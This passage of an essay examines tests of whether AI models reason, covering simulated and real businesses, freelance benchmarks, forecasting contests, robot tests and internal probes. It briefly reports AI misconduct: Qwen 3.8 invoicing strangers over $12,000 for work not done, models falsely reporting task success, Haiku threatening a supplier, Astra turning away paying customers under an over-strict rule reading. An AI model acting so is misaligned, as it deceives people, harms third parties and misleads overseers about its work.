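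The simplest way to find out is to write the advice into a program and run it in the simulation. The program would follow fixed rules: email every wholesaler the same request, choose the lowest quote, charge the reference price from an ordinary shop, and reorder whenever it had less than a week's stock. Astra's $15,515 would be almost no evidence of reasoning if the program finished the year with $15,000, but much stronger evidence if the program went bankrupt after a supplier cheated it. A model's score could then be how much more money it finishes with than the program.

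Testers could also change the demand formula halfway through the year. Suppose sales of a product drop from 10 cans a day to 7 because office workers nearby have started working from home. Random variation hides the change at first, but after two weeks the machine has sold about 98 cans instead of the expected 140. If daily sales vary as they would with independent customers, the standard deviation of the two-week total is about 12, so a shortfall of 42 is very unlikely to be chance. A model that keeps track of its sales should notice by then and order less, while one that follows a routine will keep ordering more than it can sell.

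A stranger change would be more informative still. Customers might start to treat a low price as a sign of poor quality, so that sales rise with the price up to a point. Retail advice would then mislead the model, and it could correct its prices only by using its own sales figures. The testers would need to check that a person can discover the new rule, because otherwise they could learn little from the model's failure.

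Testers can check reactions to surprises involving suppliers more exactly, by comparing the change in the model's estimate with the change the evidence justifies. Suppose 10% of suppliers are dishonest, and that dishonest suppliers deliver late 80% of the time and honest ones 20% of the time. After one late delivery, the chance that a supplier is dishonest rises from 10% to 31%. After a second, it rises to 64% if the delays are independent. If testers gave the model these figures and asked for its estimate after each delivery, they could see whether it overreacts or hardly reacts. Haiku's threats over a single missing delivery were an extreme overreaction. The same check might show whether the suppliers' behavior justified Fable 5.2's distrust or whether it would have distrusted them whatever they did.

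Such questions might alert the model to the test, so it would be best to ask them in a separate copy of the run and let the original continue. Copies would also avoid the problem that long runs drift apart. Testers could save the simulation on day 180, with its stock, emails and notes, and start many short runs from that point. The main supplier would go out of business in half of these runs and carry on as before in the rest. Because all the runs would share the same first six months, comparing the two groups would show how the model responded to losing the supplier.

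## Real customers, paid work and future events

The designers of a simulated business decide how its customers and suppliers behave. A test in the real economy exposes the model to events that the testers did not plan. Real buyers also judge what the model offers, and they have no stake in the debate about reasoning and rarely care how a seller worked out what to offer. However, the testers give up most of their control.

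In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's game with an employment test, which would measure progress toward human-level AI by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson wanted general systems that people could teach to do any of these jobs. Without that condition, a thousand specialised programs could pass even if none of them could cope with a new job.

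In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI would have to design products, negotiate with manufacturers and run the marketing, though people could approve steps such as opening a bank account. The test has to require retail because a program could otherwise stake the whole $100,000 on one fair bet at nine to one and have a one in ten chance of reaching $1 million without any business skill.

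### Fifteen businesses that lost money

Andon Labs ran a much smaller test of this kind, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and published the results in December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Three models each invented and started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. They had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting, email and a browser, and could create further agents to help. They could not contact strangers to make sales, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

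All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 and $254 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 and $503 | 11 | $697.91 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 and $311 | 1 | $128.00 |

Andon Labs ranked the three models by average profit, and Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service, and read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. All three models lost money on average, so a program that spent nothing would have ranked above them.

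Doing little may still have been a sensible decision. Fable's businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they spent about $1,711, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. Funeral programmes brought in the most, $338, but that business also had the largest loss. When each sale costs more than it brings in and the contest ends in three days, a model should stop advertising. A person building a business might accept the same losses to learn which advertisements work, but in a 77-hour ranking those losses only count against the model.

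Every sale came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal gives a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales, and Fable would have nearly broken even. But established shops have reviews and returning customers, so 4% is a hard standard for a three-day-old website.

The ranking is also weak evidence about which model is better at business. Randomly reassigning Astra and Fable's ten losses, five to each model, would produce a gap at least as large as the real one about a quarter of the time. The businesses opened on 30 November, during the Christmas shopping season, and one of Fable's was called Santa Picked Up, so another week might have favoured other ideas.

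A similar trial in September ended with no revenue. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Most chose to sleep for much of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. If a few of the strangers had paid, Qwen would have won easily, so testers cannot treat a payment as proof that the work was good.

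The seven models used about $2,800 worth of computing and spent $360 on everything else. The losses in Andon Labs' test exclude computing costs, so the true losses were larger.

### A shop with a lot of help

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a model run a real shop for much longer than three days. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, began selling goods from a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's messaging system.

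Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When an employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all the customers, Claudius sounded like a competent manager and called this an excellent point. Anthropic reports that it later announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

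Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop's next phase, in which it did much better. It rarely had a losing week, and Claudius expanded to New York and London. Claudius now ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for each item, and had software to track customers. Making it check prices and delivery times before quoting them was one of the most effective changes. People devised that procedure, so the model deserves only part of the credit for the better quotes. The staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the models.

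Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

Real customers produced situations that a designer would be unlikely to invent. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. A model could have memorised that law and still failed here, because it also had to notice that the law applied to a friendly chat about onions.

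In June 2026, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better at running the machine. His company built it, and he did not cite a comparison with human shopkeepers. The agents also had help from the company's staff, who would order goods and restock machines for a fee, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Running a café was harder, and ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running one in Stockholm before a GPT model replaced it.

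### Freelance projects

Freelance work gives testers far more cases than a handful of shops do. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by paying experienced freelancers for work they had already done. Each project has a client's brief, the files needed to do the job, and a professional's finished work. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

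The researchers excluded a lot of ordinary work, including projects that needed a team, conversations with the client or weeks of waiting to see results. They also excluded content writing, because models could already do much of it, so the index probably understates what models can do in the whole freelance market. But the lack of client conversations also matters, because clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft.

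Three evaluators compare the model's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but because almost everything fails, two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The researchers therefore rechecked every pass. They also rechecked a sample of 50 projects and found no work that evaluators had wrongly failed, but with a sample of that size, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score in 2025.

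| Date | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% could vary by chance by about six points either way, which is too little to explain the rise.

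Better conditions explain some of the increase. In 2025 the models spent an average of $2.34 on each project. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose computing cost more. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also describes a new step in which a separate agent inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. The organisation did not run the new models under the old conditions, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from the models and how much from the conditions.

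The same update shows why people still judge the projects. An automated judge tuned on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of its 3D model. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file.

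### How much of the work is new?

Exact recall probably doesn't explain success on the index, because the researchers keep 230 of the projects private and none of the briefs can be found by searching the web. But a new brief often asks for a familiar kind of work. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a stone of a different shape. That ring may have been new, but rings, stones and ways of drawing them are common in training data. A model might therefore be able to apply a familiar method to the new brief, as it might when summing the numbers from 1 to 137 instead of 1 to 100.

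The early successes fit that explanation. In 2025 the models did best at logos, advertisements, reports, sound editing and code for interactive charts, all of which have many published examples. Some of their failures also suggest that they matched appearances without a consistent idea of the object. For example, a house might change between pictures meant to show it from different angles. Other failures had simpler causes, such as corrupted files, which affected 17.6% of the models' work.

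The models' success rate stayed level or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer, so accumulated errors are probably not the main obstacle. In July, the models still could not do some quick jobs, such as writing down music by ear or trying out a fast-moving game.

The professionals also relied on familiar forms. The recruited freelancers had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs, and a client who orders a floor plan does not want a new kind of floor plan. A buyer's approval shows that the work is useful, but not that it required independent reasoning. To test for that, testers could ask each freelancer how many similar jobs they had done, then compare the models' results on routine and unusual projects. They could also write two versions of a brief, one with an odd requirement, such as a ring that separates into two.

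Work inside an organisation usually comes with a less complete brief. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from their own workplace, Epoch AI, where a worker has to gather much of the context. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average. Hong (2026) assessed later versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

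### Questions about the future

In a forecasting contest, a model cannot have memorised the answers and nobody can leak them, because the questions are about future events. The website Metaculus runs contests in which AI forecasting systems compete with people on subjects such as politics, business and science.

In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026) says in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this lead is far too small to show that the professionals were better. In the scores below, a negative number means that the bots did worse.

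| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The tie holds only for a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

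Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that enters such contests, and had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, and the news agency AFP reported that no AI system had won before.

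A good forecast may need little reasoning. Suppose a contest asks 100 questions about whether a certain company will announce a merger by a certain date, and the answer is yes for 10 of them. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who knows only the base rate, or how often such events usually happen, can answer 10% every time and average 0.090, while someone who answers 50% every time averages 0.250.

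An expert might be able to divide the companies into 50 with an 18% chance of a merger and 50 with a 2% chance. This takes real knowledge, but it improves the expected score only from 0.090 to 0.084. Most of the improvement over blind guessing comes from knowing the base rate.

Comparing a bot directly with professional forecasters is a stronger test, because they know about base rates too. But both may be copying the same crowd forecast. Many public questions have prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a forecast, and a bot that can search the web may be able to look up that price.

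That possibility matters for ForecastBench, an ongoing test that gives forecasters the market price with some of its questions. Its organisers announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Dominus (2026) then compared the entrants with a program that repeats the price (*The Copier Line*). Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after an allowance for luck. The allowance is necessary because a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly identify about 26 of 527 forecasters as better than the price if all of them were only as good as it.

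The best AI system and the typical superforecaster both came close to the market price, so their parity on these questions may mean only that both knew when to keep a good estimate. That skill is useful, but copying can produce it. A fairer measure of reasoning would be how much a forecaster improves on the base rate and any market price, preferably on questions without a market.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that, so if the account is accurate, luck would be a good explanation only if tens of thousands of people had tried. But the system could have made money without predicting anything better than the crowd, by noticing when a price moved on one market and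 buying on another before the price there caught up.

### Luck, help and missing comparisons

Each of these tests needs a different comparison to show what the model contributed.

| Test | Size | Outside help | A useful missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make Me a Million-Bench | 15 businesses for 77 hours | Requests for human help, including 21 from Astra | People starting businesses under the same rules |
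| Project Vend | A few shops over many months | Staff who restocked the shops and stepped in when things went wrong | The first model with the later tools and procedures |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects | A complete brief, and a critic agent by July 2026 | New models under the 2025 conditions |
| Metaculus contests | Many questions each season | Research tools and procedures that developers built | A program that uses only base rates and market prices |

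More cases would reduce the effect of luck on the results. If losses kept varying as much as they did in Andon Labs' test, it would take about 25 businesses per model to have a good chance of confirming a gap as large as the one between Astra and Fable. The other problems would remain, however many cases were added. For example, data from a thousand shops with the same helpful staff would give a precise measurement of the model and staff together, but would not show how much the model contributed.

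Testers also can't rerun a week of real trading with one thing changed. Andon Labs has tried to work around this limit with what ZenML calls digital clones, simulations that start from a copy of a real business at a particular moment. Copies of Claudius's shop could start just before the request for onions and differ only in the model or the contract, like the branched Vending-Bench runs suggested earlier. The records and earlier conversations would be real, but the simulation would have to generate whatever customers say after that point.

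## Tests with robots and physical space

In Project Vend, a model ordered the drinks but people had to put them in the fridge. In tests with robots, the model also does some of the physical work, or at least decides where a robot goes and what it picks up.

### Why use a body?

Physical situations vary too much for training to cover them all. Ten objects on a table with 100 possible places can be arranged in about 6 × 10^19 ways, even with the lighting and each object's orientation fixed, so a model can't have seen most of these arrangements in training. Actions also have immediate consequences. If a robot holds a cup badly, the cup slips and the robot has to react. And people rarely write down the details of physical actions. A recipe may include pouring in the milk, but not how far to tilt the carton as it empties. Together with the grounding arguments described earlier, these features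 make physical tasks a promising way to expose a model that only repeats text.

A robot can fail a test because it sees or moves badly, even if its reasoning is sound. It can also succeed without reasoning, as a factory arm does when it repeats one movement for years.

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested a well-known test in which a robot enters an unfamiliar American house and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. In 2023, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to handle the physical world as skilfully as the real one. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. The coffee test is probably the better test of reasoning, because beavers build dams largely by instinct, while people have to learn how to use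 a coffee machine.

The coffee test uses an unfamiliar house to make the task new to the robot, but a demonstration of household skill may have no such control. The roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 challenges, such as hanging up a buttoned shirt and opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. If a robot has practised a chore with the same shirt, its success shows skill, but not that it could work out a new chore.

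Researchers can also test physical understanding without making a model move anything. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) gave models a list of changes a robot had made, such as opening a fridge and putting a tomato inside, and asked them to put shuffled pictures of the results in order. With three pictures, GPT-5 got 85% of neighbouring pairs right and people got 94%. With ten, GPT-5 got 47% and people 95%. Lucky guesses are rarer in longer sequences, which would lower the score of a model that often guesses but not the scores of people who understand what happened.

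The models also did better on right-handed actions than left-handed ones. Most people are right-handed, so this bias probably comes from the training data. It is a sign of imitation, because a tomato moves the same way whichever hand holds it.

### Robots trained to copy

Many robot controllers learn by literal imitation. A person steers a robot arm through a task many times while software records the camera images and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts the controller to produce similar movements when it receives similar images. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also receives a written instruction. A controller trained this way may have learned to do the task or only to replay a movement.

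LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for these controllers, hardly tests whether they are imitating or reasoning independently. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to notice. Leading controllers succeed at these tasks more than 90% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the goals and the surroundings. In one of the original tasks, a robot arm puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the empty place where the bottle usually stood. When the instruction was just "xxx", the arm still reached for the salad dressing. These mistakes resemble answering 5,050 when asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100 without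 the multiples of 7.

The controllers OpenVLA and π0 failed completely when an object was moved by more than 0.2 simulator units, while the stronger π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. The models could put a bowl on a stove and turn on the stove as separate tasks, but failed when one instruction asked for both.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten controllers under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for four of the controllers under five of the changes.

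| Controller | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Instruction rewritten | Objects moved or added | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 4.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% | 79.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 34.3% | 59.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% | 85.8% |

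Drops in performance after a camera move are weak evidence about reasoning. Moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image, and a controller trained from one viewpoint has not learned to adjust for that.

OpenVLA-OFT seemed to cope well with reworded instructions because it ignored them. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success hardly changed on one group of tasks, and it got much worse only on long tasks. They then asked controllers for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm often reached for the original object.

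Such a controller might still be able to follow instructions. If each scene in the demonstrations goes with only one task, the picture is enough to identify the task, and the controller can learn it without using the words. Demonstrations in which one scene allows several tasks might fix that.

Later controllers do much better. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus. With the arm in a new starting pose, its controller succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the best of the ten controllers tested in 2025. New viewpoints and large rearrangements still cause trouble. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), one version of a new design solved 71 tasks that the baseline failed when the camera was changed, and failed 9 that the baseline solved. A second version gained almost nothing, solving 31 tasks that the baseline failed and failing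 28 that the baseline solved.

These controllers are less brittle, but the seven changes leave the goal of each task the same. A high score on LIBERO-Plus therefore shows that a controller can do a practised task in new conditions, not that it can work out a new task.

Success on LIBERO may not carry over to other simulated tasks either. On a benchmark from NVIDIA, π0's success rate was 6.4% or lower in all three sets of trials listed. NVIDIA says the benchmark's ranking of controllers closely matches the ranking from RoboArena, which tests them in the real world.

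### A language model in charge

Some robotics companies divide the work between a language model that decides what to do and a vision-language-action (VLA) model that moves the joints. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the language model, which steered a small wheeled robot with no arms using commands such as "drive", "rotate" and "navigate to". The robot's job was to deliver butter in a building, and five shorter tasks tested parts of that job.

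| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Identify the one that probably holds butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

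Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models, at 40% overall, while three people averaged 95%. The people used the same commands, so the robot's clumsiness cannot explain the gap, and they did not know the tasks or the building in advance. The order of the models is much less certain, because each had five attempts at each task and Gemini beat Claude Opus 4.1 by one success in 30 attempts.

Some failures and successes had little to do with reasoning. Claude suspected the right bag but turned too far while trying to get a better view, wrote "I'm lost!" and gave up. Claude also had the best score at planning a route, 60%, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed it to luck. The models kept aiming straight at the target, through walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot sometimes drifted around the corner. The clearest failures of judgement came when the robot needed neither good vision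 nor careful steering. Grok 4, for example, told the recipient that the butter had arrived and left six seconds later.

These scores date from October 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. Drone-Bench, another test from Andon Labs, includes models up to mid-2026. *Project Pilot*, by Anthropic and Andon Labs, describes the test's goal as making a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. The test has five parts: building a 3D model of the office from video, working out where the drone is, flying between rooms, spotting the person, and following them.

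The models write programs to control the drone instead of steering it themselves. Andon Labs explains in a LessWrong thread, *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, that steering one command at a time was too slow to follow anyone, and that models were very bad at it.

AI experts at Andon Labs, who were not full-time roboticists, built their own solution with the help of coding agents, so the baseline reflects people and AI together rather than people alone. Claude Fable 5, the best of 15 models, matched or beat this baseline on every part except the 3D model, where the best result was about 47% of the baseline. These figures are from the best of ten runs; on average, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three parts.

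On a real drone, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than the baseline program did. But the errors in its 3D model also disrupted its navigation, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

Published methods exist for all five parts, so a model can do much of the work by adapting code it has seen. One step looks more like reasoning. Fable 5 had to find the tilt of the drone's camera, and estimated it to within four degrees from the grout lines between the floor tiles, which seem to meet in the distance. The method is in textbooks, but the model had to recognize that it could use it on this floor.

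### Floor plans from photographs

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which uses no robot, gives a model about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and asks it to draw the floor plan. The model has to recognise the same room from different angles and work out how the rooms connect. It draws plans for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes as it goes.

A random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In the ranking of late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human baseline. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.497. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the top three when the test came out in May, scored 0.265. The human baseline covers only 12 of the 50 apartments. If those were unusually hard or easy, the tie would disappear. A fair comparison would use Carbon's score on the same 12.

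Half of the score depends on which rooms connect. Andon Labs divides the number of connections the two plans share by the number that appear in either plan. Suppose an apartment's hall leads to a kitchen, bathroom, bedroom and living room, and the living room leads to a balcony. A model that ignores the photographs and draws every room opening off the hall gets four of the five connections right and adds a wrong one. The plans then share four of six connections, so this part of the score is 0.67 before any rescaling.

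Andon Labs argues that turning photographs into a floor plan requires "genuine intelligence", but knowledge of typical apartments helps too. It says the best models record common layouts in their notes. A better baseline than a random plan would be a program that is given a list of an apartment's rooms and always draws the most common layout for them. Testers could also include some unusual apartments, such as one with a bedroom that can be reached only through the kitchen, and compare the scores with those for typical apartments.

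The score also leaves out some information a robot would need. Room sizes don't affect it, and a mirror image of the correct plan gets full marks because rotations and reflections count as correct. A robot following the mirrored plan would turn left where it should turn right.

### Knowing when the task is done

A robot also has to recognise when it has finished a task, which a test called VIGIL measures separately. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, ran 20 models through 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. In a typical episode, a model has to find a lamp and turn it on. It sees only the robot's camera view and gets no feedback on whether an action worked. It has to end the episode by reporting the result.

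VIGIL gives two scores. World completion is the share of episodes that end with the goal met, such as the lamp being on. Benchmark success also requires a correct report. If the model turns on the lamp but then keeps moving until it runs out of steps, the episode counts toward the first score but not the second. The last column below is the second score divided by the first.

| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached and correctly reported | Share of reached goals that were correctly reported |
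|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 98% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 92% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with written reasoning | 30.7% | 26.4% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 84% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, but their full success rates differed by 19.7 percentage points. A test that scored only the state of the house would have shown almost no difference between them. In about half of the episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it never made a report and mostly spent its remaining steps moving around. We would expect this from a model that has learned which actions usually go with an instruction but does not keep track of what they achieve.

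A model that always reported success would get 100% in the last column, so a high share there does not prove that a model knows when it has finished. Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9% of all episodes, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the model had made no progress. The models may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a way to quit.

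Chen and colleagues then tested whether poor navigation explained the failures. They told the models when something blocked their path or an object was out of reach, but not whether they had reached the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its full success rate rose by 13.0. InternVL ran into obstacles much less often, but its full success rate rose by only 1.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports but ran out of steps more often, and its full success rate rose by only 0.9 points. Better movement therefore helps mainly models that already recognize what they have done.

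Models may also report poorly because they have trouble with the format, which required a special command. Testers could check by pausing an episode and asking in plain words whether the lamp is on. If a model answers correctly but never reports, it can identify the lamp's state, and its failure to report has another cause, such as trouble with the command. Training can also help. *Capek 0.5* (2026) describes a model for robots that improved on Qwen3.6 in both scores.

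### Supplying the eyes and the hands

Testers can check whether reasoning is the weak point by doing the seeing and moving for the model. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) did some of this with a range of models and robot bodies.

When models controlled a robot arm directly on LIBERO tasks, the best one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded only 5.5% of the time. All the models did far better when a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement and they could accept or change it. But MolmoAct did better still on its own, so these results are little evidence that the language models contributed anything. Berman and colleagues therefore added three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone. Mythos Preview completed a significant share of them with MolmoAct's help, so it must have supplied something that MolmoAct lacked.

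Help with perception mattered too. Mythos Preview's success on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on a picture to learn which object was there and how far away it was. Extra depth maps made little difference. In a trial with a real four-legged robot, Grok 4.1 Fast mistook its target's reflection in a glass door for the target and headed for the door, which was a reasonable plan given that mistake.

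In another task, the model received a map of a hallway and had to write every command before the robot moved. A separate controller handled the robot's legs, and there was no camera. Most models struggled at first, but Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed a trial, even after 20 practice runs. Poor vision and balance cannot explain these failures, but errors in estimating how far each command would move the robot might, because small errors add up over a long route.

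Berman and colleagues came closest to changing a physical rule when they put invisible walls in the robot's way or secretly distorted its commands. With the invisible walls, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% and Opus 4.7 scored 3%. The models still had to rely on the camera, so errors in perception may have caused some of the failures.

A cleaner test would run one task in five versions. Suppose a model has to make a simulated robot drop a cup onto a mark on a table, and it sees the scene correctly 50% of the time, moves the arm correctly 10% of the time and chooses the right plan 90% of the time. If these are independent, it completes the full task 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5% of the time.

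| Version | What the model receives | Success | What could cause a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full task | Camera images and control of the joints | 4.5% | Perception, movement or reasoning |
| Perfect perception | The exact position of every object | 9% | Movement or reasoning |
| Perfect movement | Reliable commands to grasp, carry and release | 45% | Perception or reasoning |
| Both | Exact positions and reliable commands | 90% | Reasoning, or confusion about the commands |
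| Both, with a changed rule | The same, in a world with different physics | Depends on whether the model finds the rule | Mainly failure to work out the new rule |

Independence implies that the first rate times the fourth equals the second times the third, so testers can check this assumption. Here both products are 4.05%.

The 90% in the fourth version could still come from a familiar template of holding the cup above the mark and letting go. In the fifth version, that template always fails because a falling cup drifts 2 cm to the left for every centimetre it drops. The model practises with releases from 5 cm and 10 cm, where the cup lands 10 cm and 20 cm to the left. A model that only corrects its last miss will learn to aim 20 cm to the right, so the testers then require a release from 15 cm. A model that has found the rule aims 30 cm to the right on its first attempt, while one that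 repeats its last correction misses by 10 cm.

People should try the fifth version with the same commands, to confirm that the rule can be discovered. The list of positions should also include objects that don't matter, because a list of only the cup and the mark would show the model which objects do.

Some supporters of embodied tests would reject this design. Wang and colleagues describe the view that intelligence arises from sensing and moving, and on that view the fourth and fifth versions remove what the test should measure. The remaining task is close to an ARC game about cups. A model could pass it and still be unable to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, so testers interested in that ability still need the full task.

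## Evidence from inside the models

In the cup test, a model that aims 30 cm to the right may have worked out how cups fall, or it may only have continued the series 10, 20, 30. Testers who can only watch the model's behaviour have to find a situation in which these two processes would lead to different actions. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine how it gets from the question to the answer.

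### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a representation, that depends on the token and the text before it. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each representation contains 1,024 numbers.

A probe is a simple program that researchers train to read information out of these lists. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model is summing the numbers from 1 to 137, leaving out the multiples of 7, and a probe can read the total of those multiples, 1,330, before the model answers. The model may still not be using that total, since it might have memorized the answer, 8,123.

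To find out, researchers can replace the activity that represents 1,330 with activity that represents 1,340 and let the model continue. If it now answers 8,113, it was using that number. This intervention is like editing a written step, but it also works on calculations the model never writes down. A probe finds only a correlation, so a causal claim needs an intervention. Interventions need controls because almost any large disturbance will change what a model does.

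### A planning puzzle with meaningless names

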